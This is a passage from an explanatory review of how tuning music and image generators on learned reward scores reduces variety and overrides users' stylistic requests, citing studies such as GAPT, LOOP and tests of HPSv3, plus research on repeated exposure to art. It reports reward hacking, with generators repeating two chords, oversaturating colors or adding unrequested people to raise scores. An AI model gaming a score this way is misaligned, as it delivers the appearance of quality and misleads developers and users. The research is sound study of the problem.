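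The base model learned from the melodies and chords of existing songs. It produces varied chords, but they often clash with the melody. Finished songs contain few mistakes, so the model gets little practice in recovering from its own. Reinforcement learning provides that practice, because the model plays along with thousands of melodies and receives a reward at the end of each. The main reward, for harmonic fit, came from models trained to distinguish real pairings of melody and chords from random ones. Like a predicted rating, this reward can be high for reasons other than good music.

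Training led the program to use a few simple chords that go tolerably well with almost any melody. The researchers penalized playing the same chord more than four times in a row, but a program can avoid that penalty by alternating between two chords. They also included a KL penalty, with β = 0.001, and found it insufficient.

Their remedy, generative adversarial post-training or GAPT, adds a second reward for resembling real music. It uses another network, called a discriminator, which learns to tell the program's chord sequences from those in real songs. If D is the probability that the discriminator assigns to a sequence being real, the extra reward is

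−log(1 − D)

which increases as the sequence becomes harder to tell from real ones. The discriminator sees only the chords, not the melody. A dull alternation of two chords is easy to identify and gets little of this reward, while a realistic sequence that ignores the melody loses the reward for fit.

Unlike a fixed reward model, the discriminator also keeps learning from the program's latest output. If the program starts to overuse one realistic progression, that progression becomes a clue that the program wrote the music, and the reward for using it falls.

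The two networks have to improve at a similar pace, because a discriminator that recognizes every attempt as generated gives the program no indication of which attempts were better. For the first 200 steps, the researchers updated the discriminator once for every five updates of the program. After that, they updated it only when the program had become fairly good at passing for real, which they defined as an average extra reward above 1 over the last three updates, corresponding to a D of roughly 63%.

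The researchers measured harmony as the share of the time that the melody note belongs to the current chord, and variety with the Vendi score. On melodies from songs held back from training, the results were as follows:

| | Melody fits the chord | Effective number of chord sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 36.8% | 29.5 |
| Tuned for harmonic fit | 47.6% | 20.8 |
| Tuned for fit and realism | 49.7% | 26.6 |
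| Real songs | 72.7% | 27.9 |

Tuning for fit alone removed nearly a third of the base model's variety. Adding the second reward restored most of it and slightly improved the harmony. The two tuned versions in the table differ only in that reward, so the comparison isolates its effect. Another reinforcement learning method gave the same pattern, with an effective number of 16.9 without the discriminator and 26.6 with it. The base model had slightly more variety than the real songs, but some of that was probably error, since its chords clashed more often.

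The losses were larger on a collection of songs not used in training. The effective number fell from 16.4 for the base model to 8.0 with the fit reward alone and to 11.3 with both rewards. The real songs in that collection had an effective number of 11.0.

Twelve experienced musicians then played with three systems on a keyboard, in varying order and without knowing which was which. The systems were the base model, GAPT and a reproduction of ReaLchords, a 2024 system that also learns from harmonic fit but has no reward for realism. With each system, the musicians played a set melody, improvised with a change of key halfway through, and improvised while watching the upcoming chords. Each task took one or two minutes. Afterward they used a five-point scale to rate statements that the harmony matched their melody, that the system adapted quickly and that they felt in control.

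GAPT had the highest average for speed of adaptation, control and how well the harmony matched, but its lead over ReaLchords was statistically significant only for the first two. One musician said the harmony of ReaLchords was fine, but "it just keeps giving me the same two chords". Another said the base model's chords didn't really match, though the model sometimes tried novel progressions.

Among these music studies, this is the clearest case of players objecting to sameness caused by a reward. The ratings are less conclusive than the comments, though. ReaLchords had learned from only one of GAPT's three song collections, and its training lacked a term that encourages varied choices. The musicians didn't play with the version that differs from GAPT only in the extra reward. Wu and colleagues also didn't ask the musicians which system they enjoyed most or how varied they found the chords,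 so the link between variety and the feeling of control is an inference.

The comments fit the earlier point about when people can notice lost variety. In the live sessions, ReaLchords matched the melody about as well as GAPT did, with 46.2% of the melody fitting its chords compared with 46.7% for GAPT. A rater who heard ten seconds of each might well have found them equally good.

### How closely music reward models track listeners

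The harm done by tuning against a score depends on how often the score is right, and for music it is right most of the time but far from always. Ma and colleagues found that even strong general-purpose models that accept audio, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, struggle to agree with human choices more than 80% of the time. Part of their benchmark comes from Music Arena, a public site where people compare generated pieces. They removed every vote for a tie or for "both bad" from that part, which left less than half of the 2,800 recorded comparisons. Accuracy there therefore covers only cases in which a listener had a preference, and a reward model isn't penalized for scoring two pieces differently when listeners hear no difference.

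*TuneJury* shows that its reward model was more accurate when the predicted scores for two clips were further apart. Overall, the model picked the clip that people preferred in 70.9% of 2,035 test pairs. It was right 97% of the time when the scores differed by more than about 2.6 points, but only 46% of the time, no better than chance, when they differed by less than about 0.13.

This matters more as tuning proceeds. Early on, the generator produces both good clips and obvious failures, and the reward model scores them differently. Once the failures are gone, the remaining clips have similar scores, and training relies more on comparisons the reward model can't make reliably. The method used for the piano generator makes this worse because it divides score differences by the spread of scores within each group. If eight clips have nearly identical scores, their tiny differences end up counting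 as much as large ones did earlier.

Tuning also changes the kind of music that the reward model has to score. *TuneJury* notes that a reward model may score everything from a new generator too high or too low, because the new music differs in timbre or mixing from its training examples. The same could happen with a heavily tuned generator, since its output may differ from any music that people rated for the training data.

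Comparisons with real songs give some idea of the resulting errors. In the tests of *DiffRhythm+*, Audiobox Aesthetics gave real songs 7.16 for enjoyment and the tuned full-length generator 7.44. It gave 7.12 to YuE, the generator that 30 human listeners rated highest. SongEval did better in the same tests, ranking real songs first on every scale and giving them 3.82 for musicality. But the song generator in *JAM* reached 4.29 on that scale after three rounds of tuning on SongEval's scores. The two papers used different test songs, so their scores aren't directly comparable. They do suggest that a scoring model can rank real music correctly and still give very high marks to a generator trained on its scores.

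FAD, which measures distance from real music, rose in two of these studies, but it tracks listeners' preferences poorly. Huang and colleagues chose their replacement for it partly by using a test that counts small random changes in note timing as damage. Developers therefore have no reliable automatic way to tell whether tuning has removed expressive timing.

### What happens to expression

An experiment by Liu and colleagues indicates how reward models respond to more rigid timing. They took the timing of each sung word from real songs and moved it back to the previous quarter of a beat. At 120 beats per minute, the fastest tempo they allowed in this calculation, a word could move by up to 125 milliseconds, far more than typical microtiming. They then generated songs with the original and altered timing.

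Predicted enjoyment fell from 7.423 to 7.416, and predicted musicality from 4.29 to 4.26. These changes are tiny compared with the normal differences between songs. In informal listening, the researchers found the songs with altered timing about as appealing as the unaltered ones, but the voices sounded more "electronic". They attribute this to the loss of the small deviations that singers make, such as when they breathe or stretch a phrase.

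The reward models' scores hardly changed when the timing was altered, although people could hear the difference in character. If that holds generally, tuning with a reward model would do little to protect natural timing, but it would not push toward rigid timing either. The small differences in score favored the original timing, which could be because the altered timing also made the words harder to understand. The experiment is only suggestive, because the listening was internal and the paper reports no ratings from it.

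None of these papers measures expressive timing before and after preference optimization, and some of the systems allow little change in it. The accompaniment program places every chord on a grid of sixteenth notes, which rules out expressive timing. In the song generator, the user supplies the timing of the words. Ziv and colleagues measured tempo over stretches of more than three seconds, which is too coarse to show the timing of individual notes. Jonason and colleagues measured the range of loudness but not whether the playing grows louder and softer with the phrase.

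In the listening tests, raters judged enjoyment, musicality or sound quality, and the musicians judged how well the accompaniment responded to their playing. Nobody asked listeners whether a tuned model's playing was less expressive or less individual than the base model's. Testing this would require a generator that controls the timing and loudness of each note, recordings from several stages of tuning, and listeners who know the style.

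## What happens to images when a model is trained on aesthetic scores?

Tuning an image generator on aesthetic scores usually makes its pictures more polished. Some generators produce polished pictures even when a user asks for a blurred, gloomy or disordered one. This is more direct evidence of a loss than the music studies provide, because the user has said what they want.

Developers began tuning image generators this way in 2023. Many are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture appears. DDPO, a method by Black and colleagues, treats each step as a decision in reinforcement learning. Only the finished picture gets a score, and training makes the steps that led to high-scoring pictures more likely. DRaFT, from the same year, calculates how small changes to the generator would change the score and adjusts the generator to raise it. *Understanding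 Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) notes that the DRaFT paper reported models that sometimes lost diversity and developed visual patterns specific to the reward.

### Each score leaves its own mark

Reward hacking means raising a score by exploiting its flaws. To compare reward hacking across scores, Hong and colleagues tuned the same small generator, Janus-Pro, in four separate runs. The first used HPSv2, a predecessor of HPSv3 that predicts human preference. The second and third used scores for how well a picture matches its prompt, one from an object detector and one from a multimodal language model. The fourth combined HPSv2 with the detector's score.

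Training on HPSv2 produced vivid backgrounds and striking colors, often so saturated that the pictures looked unrealistic. Training on the two matching scores produced simpler scenes built around a single object, with less variety.

The simple compositions show that regular pictures don't have to come from raters' taste. An object detector doesn't measure taste, and a large object in a plain scene is easier to detect. But these descriptions come from looking at the output. Hong and colleagues report no diversity score and don't count how often each pattern occurs.

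All four runs also produced structural errors, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. The researchers collected 202 pairs of images, each with one structurally correct image and one flawed image for the same prompt, and checked which one common reward models scored higher. HPSv2 scored the correct image higher in 53% of pairs, hardly better than chance. An aesthetic predictor from LAION, a group that publishes open training data, did so in only 42%, and ImageReward, the best existing model, did so in 68%. Tuning a generator on such scores therefore gives it little reward for avoiding structural errors.

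Even so, tuning improved the pictures by some measures. On the WISE benchmark, tuning on HPSv2 raised realism from 0.36 to 0.45, consistency with the prompt from 0.24 to 0.30 and aesthetics from 0.38 to 0.61. Adding a detector for structural errors, which the researchers built from about 200 example images, raised realism further to 0.58 but lowered aesthetics to 0.55. However, several measures started to collapse in the HPSv2 run soon after 1,200 steps.

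Other changes appear late in training. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a reward model out of an image generator, trained it on about 800,000 of the comparisons collected for HPSv3, and used its scores to tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They kept PickScore out of the training as an independent check. Both scores rose at first. Later, PickScore leveled off or fell, while the score used in training fluctuated or stopped rising.

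By step 780, the generator sometimes added people to scenes whose prompts didn't mention any. The reward model tended to give higher scores to pictures with people, so adding a person was an easy way to raise the score. The style also drifted toward animation or illustration unless the prompt asked for realism. Liu and colleagues found that a KL penalty and limits on the size of each update delayed both changes.

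They show examples of both habits but don't say how common each was. Either one would make pictures of unrelated subjects more alike. A viewer may like seeing a figure on the shore in one picture of a lake, but probably wouldn't want one in most of a set of fifty lake pictures.

### How much variety has to go?

Some tuning methods lose less variety than others. Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning*, propose a variant of DDPO called LOOP. For each prompt it generates K pictures and compares each picture's score R with the average score of the others:

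A_i = R_i − (1/(K − 1)) Σ R_j, summing over all j other than i

Training makes pictures with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If four pictures score 6.0, 6.2, 6.4 and 7.0, the one scoring 7.0 has an A of 0.8 and the one scoring 6.0 has an A of −0.53. DDPO instead compares a picture's score with a running average from earlier in training, which may be out of date because the generator has changed since.

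With K = 4, LOOP raised the aesthetic score of Stable Diffusion 2 to 7.71, compared with 6.68 for DDPO. DDPO's pictures were also the least diverse on all four prompts tested for diversity (hippopotamus, octopus, snail and cheetah), measured as the average distance between the embeddings of pictures made from the same prompt. Both the score and the diversity of LOOP's pictures increased with K.

So one method can beat another on both counts. But Gupta and colleagues compared LOOP with DDPO, not with the untuned generator, so we don't know how much variety LOOP removed. The test was also narrow, using four prompts that each named one animal. LOOP generates K times as many pictures per prompt, so it is slower to train.

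LOOP also has no KL penalty. Gupta and colleagues left it out partly because the DDPO paper had found that the penalty made no difference to final performance, and partly because other research suggests that this kind of training keeps the model close to the base model anyway. In theory, a model tuned without a penalty eventually produces only the highest-scoring kind of picture. The variety that LOOP preserved may therefore depend on when training stopped.

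A different approach leaves the generator unchanged and tunes the random noise it starts from. Some fast generators make a picture in a single step, so the prompt and the starting noise fully determine the result. Kim, Kim and Ye (2026), in *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models*, train a second network to shift the noise toward starting points that give higher-scoring pictures:

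z′ = z + ημ(z, c) + σε, rescaled to the length of z

Here z is the original noise, c the prompt, μ the learned shift and ε fresh random noise, while η and σ set the sizes of the two changes. Kim and colleagues prove that

KL(shifted noise ‖ original noise) ≤ (η² / 2σ²) · E‖μ‖²

and their training penalizes the size of μ. Because the generator is fixed, the KL divergence between the new pictures and the old ones can't exceed the divergence between the new noise and the old. The penalty therefore limits how far the pictures can drift from the base model's.

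Using this method to tune SDXL-Turbo, a fast image generator, on the LAION aesthetic score raised its average score from 5.34 to 5.46. Kim and colleagues report that pictures generated from the same prompt remained varied throughout training.

That is encouraging, but the tuning was mild. Generating 800 pictures and keeping the highest-scoring one gave an average score of 5.71. If the scores for a prompt are roughly normally distributed, the best of 800 lies about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, so the tuned generator's gain of 0.12 is about one standard deviation. Keeping the best of four pictures would produce the same gain. Selection this mild need not reduce variety much under any method. By the same reasoning, tuning on PickScore produced a gain equal to keeping the best of about 60, which would be a harder test of whether tuning preserves variety.

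### When a user asks for an unattractive picture

The prompts in these experiments mostly left the style open. In *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested prompts that explicitly ask for something most people would find unattractive. They took 300 captions of everyday photographs and, for each one, randomly chose two to four qualities from a list of twelve that includes lighting, color, detail and emotion. A large language model, Qwen3-VL, then rewrote each caption to ask for an image that was bad on those qualities, as defined by a rating guide.

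The results are often extreme. One prompt on the project page for an earlier version, *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation*, describes a man at a table of drinks who is "small and pushed to the edge", with warped hands, melting cups and a mood of anxiety and emptiness.

Each generator made two pictures, an ordinary one from the original caption and a rough one from the rewritten prompt. Guo and colleagues then used several reward models to score both pictures against the rewritten prompt. A reward model that takes the prompt into account should usually score the rough picture higher. For comparison, they included BLIP, which matches pictures with text and was not trained on preferences.

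They ran a similar test on emotion. They used Google's image model Nano Banana to edit a picture that expressed happiness into angry, fearful and sad versions, trying to keep everything else the same. The reward models then had to choose between the happy version and the one the prompt described.

| | Rough picture preferred when it fits better | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP (no preference training) | 96.5% | 96% | 79% | 95% |
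| PickScore | 85.1% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| ImageReward | 76.2% | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv2 | 56.5% | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% | 19% | 32% | 44% |

HPSv3, the newest of these reward models, did worse than random guessing on both tests. When the prompt specified anger, it scored the happy face higher 81% of the time. In one example on Guo and colleagues' conference poster, the happy version scored 14.6, the sad one 12.8, the angry one 11.4 and the fearful one 10.6.

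But the reward models differ a great deal. PickScore chose correctly in 85% of pairs, about as often as GPT-5, which the researchers used as an outside check. The bias toward polished images is therefore strong in HPSv3 and moderate or weak in some others. Part of the difference may come from the training data, since the HPSv3 team dropped most pairs on which annotators disagreed. Guo and colleagues argue that unconventional taste would appear in those pairs.

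The first column needs some care because Qwen3-VL both wrote the prompts and judged which picture better fit each prompt. Its judgments agreed well with people's, with a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

A less obvious problem is that the rough picture was the right answer in about nine pairs in ten. For most of the models, the paper's figures for accuracy and F1, a second measure of accuracy, are consistent only if the share was about that high. A scorer that ignored the prompt and always chose the less attractive picture would therefore have done very well. The test is clear evidence that HPSv3 favors polish, but weaker evidence that BLIP and PickScore follow complicated requests. The emotion test has the same problem, because the happy face was never the right answer.

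### What the tuned generators produced

A reward model's bias matters to users only if it affects the pictures that generators make. Guo and colleagues scored each generator's two pictures with HPSv3, this time using the original caption, so that the score measured conventional polish. If a generator follows the rewritten prompt, its score should drop sharply.

| Generator | Ordinary picture | Rough picture | Drop |
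|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | 12.2 | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| DanceFlux (Flux Dev tuned on HPSv2 and CLIP) | 13.9 | 12.8 | 1.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 11.7 | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| The same, tuned on PickScore | 13.5 | 10.7 | 2.8 |
| SDXL | 8.5 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Playground 2.5 (an aesthetic variant of SDXL) | 11.3 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Nano Banana | 12.1 | 2.7 | 9.4 |

DanceFlux is the clearest failure. Even when the prompt asked for blur or gloom, its pictures were more polished than those Flux Dev made from ordinary prompts. According to Qwen3-VL, in about 64% of cases the picture DanceFlux made for such a prompt fit the request no better than its ordinary picture did. Flux Dev has probably had some aesthetic tuning too, so the full effect of tuning could be larger than this comparison shows.

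The other tuned generators did better. Playground's score dropped by as much as SDXL's, but from a higher starting point, and it satisfied the requests significantly less often than SDXL. The version of Stable Diffusion tuned on PickScore satisfied them about as often as its base model (p = 0.57), but its rough pictures were much more polished. The success measure counts even a small improvement over the ordinary picture, so a generator can succeed while softening most of what the user asked for.

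These results fit the test of reward models. HPSv2, which often gave the wrong picture the higher score, was part of the reward for the generator that failed most often, while the generator tuned on PickScore failed less often. But the two generators also differ in their base models and in how heavily their developers tuned them, so this comparison is only suggestive.

The researchers also wrote 30 prompts that were neutral except for one word naming an emotion, and used BLIP to measure how well the resulting face showed it. DanceFlux scored 0.61 for happy faces, 0.36 for sad, 0.33 for fearful and 0.27 for angry. Flux Dev scored between 0.48 and 0.51 on all four. Tuning apparently made happy faces easier to generate and the others harder. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large reached 0.89 for anger, so open generators can produce angry faces. Guo and colleagues note that earlier research found the opposite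 bias, toward negative emotions, which suggests that the direction depends on the generator and how its developers tuned it.

In most of the music and image experiments, we have to guess how much variation the audience would choose, but in this study the prompt specifies that choice. If a real user had written that prompt, DanceFlux's cheerful, well-lit picture would by definition be over-regularized for that user.

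But these prompts come from reversing a quality guide, not from real users, so they describe what raters dislike, which isn't necessarily what artists want. A photographer may want heavy grain or a small figure at the edge of the frame without wanting melted cups. The study doesn't show how often people make such requests or how disappointed they are when a generator doesn't follow them.

Nano Banana can follow these requests and still make attractive pictures. Its ordinary pictures were about as polished as Flux Dev's, and its rough ones had by far the lowest HPSv3 scores in the comparison. Among the Flux generators, Flux Krea followed the requests best. Its developers tuned it on their own taste rather than on a general score. Google doesn't publish the details of how it trained Nano Banana, so we can't tell whether the model avoided aesthetic tuning, balanced it with training on following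 instructions, or succeeded because it is a stronger model. Training on instructions alone brought little benefit in this study, where a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned to follow complex prompts did about as well as the untuned one.

### Photographs and paintings that score badly

Language models wrote the prompts, so the researchers also looked at pictures made by people. They searched a large collection of images from photography websites for deliberate blur, grain, odd lighting and similar effects, and kept 2,928. For each photograph, a language model wrote one caption describing the subject and the effect, and another describing only the subject. A generator then made a clean picture from the second caption.

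HPSv3 scored both pictures against the first caption, which asked for the effect. The clean picture scored 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. The gap was 13.2 points for effects that imitate worn or damaged film, and around 8 for both intentional blur and extreme exposure.

Some of that gap may reflect a general preference for the look of generated pictures over photographs. Repeating the comparison with ordinary, sharp photographs would test this, but Guo and colleagues don't report doing so. They do report that the gap remains large when they limit the comparison to pictures from generators without the typical polished look. The gap for film effects is 13 points, more than twice the average, which also suggests that HPSv3 penalizes the effects themselves.

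They then scored about 10,000 paintings from LAPIS, a research collection. The average was 5.86, which would have placed tenth of twelve on the HPSv3 leaderboard of August 2025, below most modern image generators. Many paintings had negative scores. Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23 and Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* scored 1.73. Attractive generated pictures can reach 10 to 15.

These numbers are striking, but they are harder to interpret than the photograph test. HPSv3's training data consisted mostly of photographs and generated pictures, so a low score for a painting may reflect unfamiliarity. Guo and colleagues argue against this by showing that a different model, BLIP, could match the paintings with their captions almost perfectly, scoring 0.996 for the right captions and 0.086 for shuffled ones. But this shows only that BLIP could recognize what the paintings depict, not that HPSv3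 could judge how well they were painted.

The comparison also doesn't test whether HPSv3 ranks the paintings as viewers do, although LAPIS includes the ratings needed to check. If most people shown *The Scream* and a glossy generated landscape would choose the landscape, HPSv3 is predicting their choices correctly. The low scores show that a high HPSv3 score is a poor definition of artistic importance, but without that check they don't show that HPSv3 is wrong about what people like at first sight.

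Guo and colleagues accept much of this. They say that the reward models find pictures that people in general find pleasing, as their developers claim. But they object to using such a score to overrule someone who has asked for something else.

### Is a pleasing default a fault?

A developer could answer that most people who type a short prompt want an attractive picture, and that blur, noise and broken shapes are usually mistakes. A generator that often produced them would disappoint far more users than it pleased. On this view, tuning the model toward general taste is a practical choice, and people with unusual needs can use other tools.

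Guo and colleagues reply that, of their twelve qualities, only a lack of clarity could count as a technical flaw, and that photographers often blur pictures deliberately to convey movement or feeling. They consider the others, such as brightness, realism and emotion, matters of style. They also argue that generators can please the majority without sacrificing the minority, as those like Nano Banana do.

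The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Guo and colleagues accept that a generator may follow general preferences when the prompt leaves the style open, but they object when it still follows them after the user has asked for something else. A defender of pleasing defaults could agree, since users can by definition change a default. The practical test is whether a generator can still depart from its default after tuning, which Nano Banana can do and DanceFlux mostly cannot.

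Accepting the default still limits people who don't know what to ask for. Someone who has never thought of putting the subject at the edge of the frame won't request it, and a tuned generator is less likely to produce it by chance. Guo and colleagues suggest that users may also adjust their taste to what the generator offers, which they call reversed alignment, but they don't test this.

They also borrow the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value capture, in which a simple measure, such as a step count or a grade average, replaces the richer goal it was supposed to serve. Training on an aesthetic score is almost a literal case, because the training rewards only the score. Whether anything is lost depends on how much the score leaves out. Sadness and fear have a place in art, but in the emotion test they lowered an image's HPSv3 score even when the prompt asked for them.

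On their poster, Guo and colleagues extend the argument to political art. They gave DanceFlux and Flux Krea the same prompts about war, pollution, censorship and inequality. In their reading, which no outside viewers confirmed, DanceFlux turned the criticism into something polished while Flux Krea kept it. HPSv3 scored DanceFlux's picture higher in all 20 pairs they report. Unlike a content filter, DanceFlux doesn't refuse the request. The user gets a picture of roughly the right subject, which makes the change easier to miss.

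### Whose taste is in the score?

An aesthetic score also reflects the people who supplied the ratings and the developers who chose them. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) audits the LAION aesthetic predictor, which supplied the score in the DDPO, LOOP and noise-tuning experiments. It concludes that the predictor reflects "imperial, realist, and male" sensibilities. It also reconstructs from public records how the predictor's creator built it, and finds similar biases in that process.

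Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that public records can't show why LAION's founder chose the datasets he did, or what the group's members think about how widely others now use the predictor. The audit also covers only the predictor, not the generators that developers tune on it. But preference optimization magnifies small gaps in score, so even a mild bias toward realism could make a heavily tuned generator produce almost only realistic images when the prompt doesn't specify a style.

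HPSv3 draws on a different and fairly narrow group of people. According to its developers' figures, which Guo and colleagues cite, 89% of the annotators were between 18 and 40. To qualify, annotators had to agree with professional artists at least 80% of the time. This probably made the labels more consistent and better informed, but it also screened out people whose taste differed from the artists'.

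Recruiting a broader group would help only partly, because a single score for everybody still averages over people who disagree. Taylor and colleagues recommend moving from a single prescriptive measure toward more pluralistic evaluation, which addresses this disagreement more directly.

Even if a score could capture human taste perfectly, it would remain an open question whether a generator should match that taste. Discussions of how to align AI with human values usually concern moral values such as wellbeing, but *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem*, by the philosopher Helliwell (2024), asks whether the problem extends to other kinds of value. According to Guo and colleagues, the paper argues that we might not want AI to be fully aligned with human aesthetic values. The AITEC Philosophy Podcast, introducing an interview with Helliwell, describes the underlying idea that future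 AI might create aesthetic value by challenging human tastes instead of imitating them.

The argument is easier to accept for art than for safety, because a picture that nobody likes does far less harm than a system that ignores human wellbeing could do. Art has also changed repeatedly because someone made work that the public at first disliked. *We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment*, a 2026 workshop paper, makes this point with Manet's *Olympia*, which a reward model trained on Parisian taste of the 1860s would have scored below the average academic picture. The paper calls this the Salon Effect, after the official exhibitions of the time, and argues that optimizing for present preferences suppresses the kind of work that later movements build on.

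This argument rests on history rather than an experiment, and one weakness is that most pictures viewers reject at first are never rediscovered. *Olympia* is famous partly because it is an exception. A generator that kept all its low-scoring pictures would mostly keep failures, and the low scores would not distinguish future masterpieces from bad pictures.

Developers can also retrain a reward model as taste changes. But people can come to like a new style only if they see it, and a heavily tuned generator may almost never show one to the raters whose choices train the next reward model.

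## Do people come to value the optimized work less?

Nobody appears to have tested whether people prefer music or pictures from a tuned generator or from its base model after several weeks of seeing or hearing both. The nearest evidence comes from studies of repeated exposure to human work and from comparisons of AI work with human work. Tuning is at most one of many differences between a song generator and a band, so a finding about AI music in general is weak evidence about tuning.

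### What a first comparison can miss

Suppose listeners rate song A 7 out of 10 at first and 0.05 points lower with each further hearing, while song B starts at 6 and gains 0.05 points each time. A would score higher in every test based on a first hearing, but B would match it after ten more hearings and score higher from then on. Tuning on first ratings would favor songs like A.

Psychologists have evidence that repeated exposure can raise or lower liking. The mere exposure effect is the tendency to like something more simply because one has met it before. Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner, in *Liking and Memory for Musical Stimuli as a Function of Exposure*, describe a model in which liking follows an inverted U, rising as a new piece becomes familiar and comfortable, then falling once boredom outweighs that benefit. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference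 Ratings* explains that people learn simple things faster, so they may get bored with them sooner. If tuning makes works simpler, people could therefore tire of them sooner. But tuning doesn't always simplify. The piano generator tuned for predicted enjoyment used a wider range of pitch and loudness than its base model.

A first comparison rarely reveals sameness, because people need several works to notice it. Suppose one generator produces eight equally common kinds of song and another produces sixteen. Tuning the accompaniment program for harmonic fit alone made about that much difference on unfamiliar songs. Two songs from the first generator have a 12.5% chance of being the same kind, compared with 6% for the second. Among five songs, the chance that at least two are the same kind is 80% for the first generator and 50% for the second.

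People may also need to put some effort into difficult work before they like it. In *When Challenging Art Gets Liked*, inexperienced viewers came to like challenging portraits more when they evaluated them repeatedly, but not when they only became familiar with them. Viewers who knew more about art came to like the portraits more through familiarity alone. A single rating from a non-expert would not capture this increase in liking.

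### Paintings seen many times

The psychologist Cutting (2003) studied why some Impressionist paintings stay famous. He took 66 works from the collection of the painter Gustave Caillebotte and paired each with another by the same artist, from about the same period and with a similar subject. He and an assistant counted how often each painting appeared in books from Cornell University's library, and found 4,232 appearances in 980 books. Adults preferred the more widely reproduced painting of a pair about 57% of the time, although they seldom remembered having seen it. Children aged 6 to 9, who had seen much less art, showed no such preference.

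Cutting then showed students a dozen or so paintings at the start of 21 lectures, for about two seconds each and without comment. Over the course, the less reproduced painting of each pair appeared four times and the other once. When 116 students later chose between the paintings in 51 pairs, they chose the more reproduced one 48% of the time, compared with 57% among students who had taken the course two years earlier without the slides. The three extra viewings shifted preferences by about 9 percentage points, and the effect was still present weeks later.

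Cutting's result goes against the idea that people will come to value optimized work less. If seeing a picture makes people like it more, the polished pictures that fill their feeds should become more popular. But Cutting used only works by respected painters, so the result might not apply to worse art.

*How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* (Meskin, Moore and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment comparing paintings by John Everett Millais, a respected nineteenth-century English painter, with those of Thomas Kinkade, a popular American artist whose work one critic called "a kitsch crime against aesthetics". According to *University of Tennessee lecturer investigates response to 'bad' art* (2013), 57 students saw the paintings over seven weeks of classes, some paintings more often than others, and then rated all 60 on a ten-point scale. The more often they had seen Kinkade's paintings,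 the less they liked them. Their ratings of Millais's paintings didn't change significantly.

Big Think adds that the students liked Kinkade slightly more than Millais at first. Critics of tuning would predict this pattern, in which people prefer the immediately pleasing picture at first but like it less over time. Meskin suggests that repeated viewing let the students notice Kinkade's garish colors and hackneyed imagery. Tuning on HPSv2 produced similarly garish colors in the image experiments.

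The evidence is thin, though. In *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism*, a reply to another critic, Cutting objects that one painter can't represent all bad art. He would want at least two "bad" and two "good" artists from the same period, with matching results within each group. But he accepts that exposure may work differently for good and bad art.

The set also contained 48 Kinkades and only 12 Millais paintings, so the students had more chance to tire of Kinkade's style. Their ratings would then have fallen because the paintings were too similar rather than because they were bad, which may be the better parallel with a generator that has lost variety. But tiring of the style can't easily explain the whole result, because it should lower the ratings of all the Kinkades, not particularly the ones the students saw most.

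Choosing the bad art is also difficult. Meskin and colleagues considered using the painter Armen Eloyan in a follow-up, but dropped him because they liked his paintings more as they saw more of them, which they took as a sign that the paintings weren't bad. If researchers exclude every supposedly bad artist whose work people like more with exposure, the results will confirm the theory whether or not it is true.

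Ratings also depend on how researchers collect them. According to *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* (2026), ratings tend to fall when people judge the same pictures repeatedly, but tend to rise when people first see the pictures without judging them and rate them afterward. Scrolling past pictures online is more like the second case, so people might grow fonder of a style there that a paid annotator would tire of.

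### Music on repeat

Research on music is equally divided. In one experiment, Szpunar and colleagues played 15-second excerpts from orchestral recordings to 40 students. In a single session, each student heard two excerpts twice, two 8 times and two 32 times. Half the students had to name the lead instrument every time, which made them listen closely. The other half listened for particular words in a story played in one ear while the music played quietly in the other.

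The close listeners gave their highest ratings, 4.65 out of 7 on average, to the excerpts they had heard 8 times. After 32 hearings, their ratings had fallen back to the level for music they had never heard. The background listeners' liking kept rising through all 32 hearings. If the same holds for generated music, people could keep liking a song more as they hear it in the background at a café, but grow tired of it if they listen closely.

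The researchers also tested short sequences of piano tones, all of the same length and loudness and outside any major or minor scale. Close listeners' average ratings stayed between 3.72 and 3.85, even for sequences they had heard 64 times. So the students tired of real recordings with expressive timing but not of mechanical tones. This doesn't show that mechanical music is better, because the students never liked the tones much and their ratings had little room to fall. It does show that expressive playing doesn't always keep listeners from tiring of a recording.

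In *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity*, Madison and Schiölde (2017) tried to make the conditions more natural. Eight musicians rated the complexity of instrumental excerpts, mostly in popular styles, and the researchers chose 40 that covered four levels. Fifteen people then listened to all 40 once a day for about four weeks, usually while doing something else, and rated them on the 1st, 10th, 19th and 28th hearing. Liking rose steadily at every level of complexity. It rose just as much for the simplest excerpts, even though listeners found them the dullest.

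This is the best evidence against the idea that people tire quickly of simple music, though the study has limits. The researchers chose the excerpts from their own record collections, and the listeners were interested enough in music to spend 40 minutes a day on it. Four of the fifteen showed a slight decline by the 19th or 28th hearing, almost entirely for the two simpler levels. None of these declines was statistically significant, but they occurred where the boredom theory predicts.

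Streaming records show what people do when nobody is running an experiment. Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2022), in *Discovery Dynamics*, studied 124 newly released songs and about 125,000 users, each of whom had encountered at least one of the songs 40 times within two months. They counted a song as played if the user let it run for at least 30 seconds, and fitted the chance of this at exposure number x with

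P(played) = Φ(0.7952 + 0.0048x − 0.0002x²)

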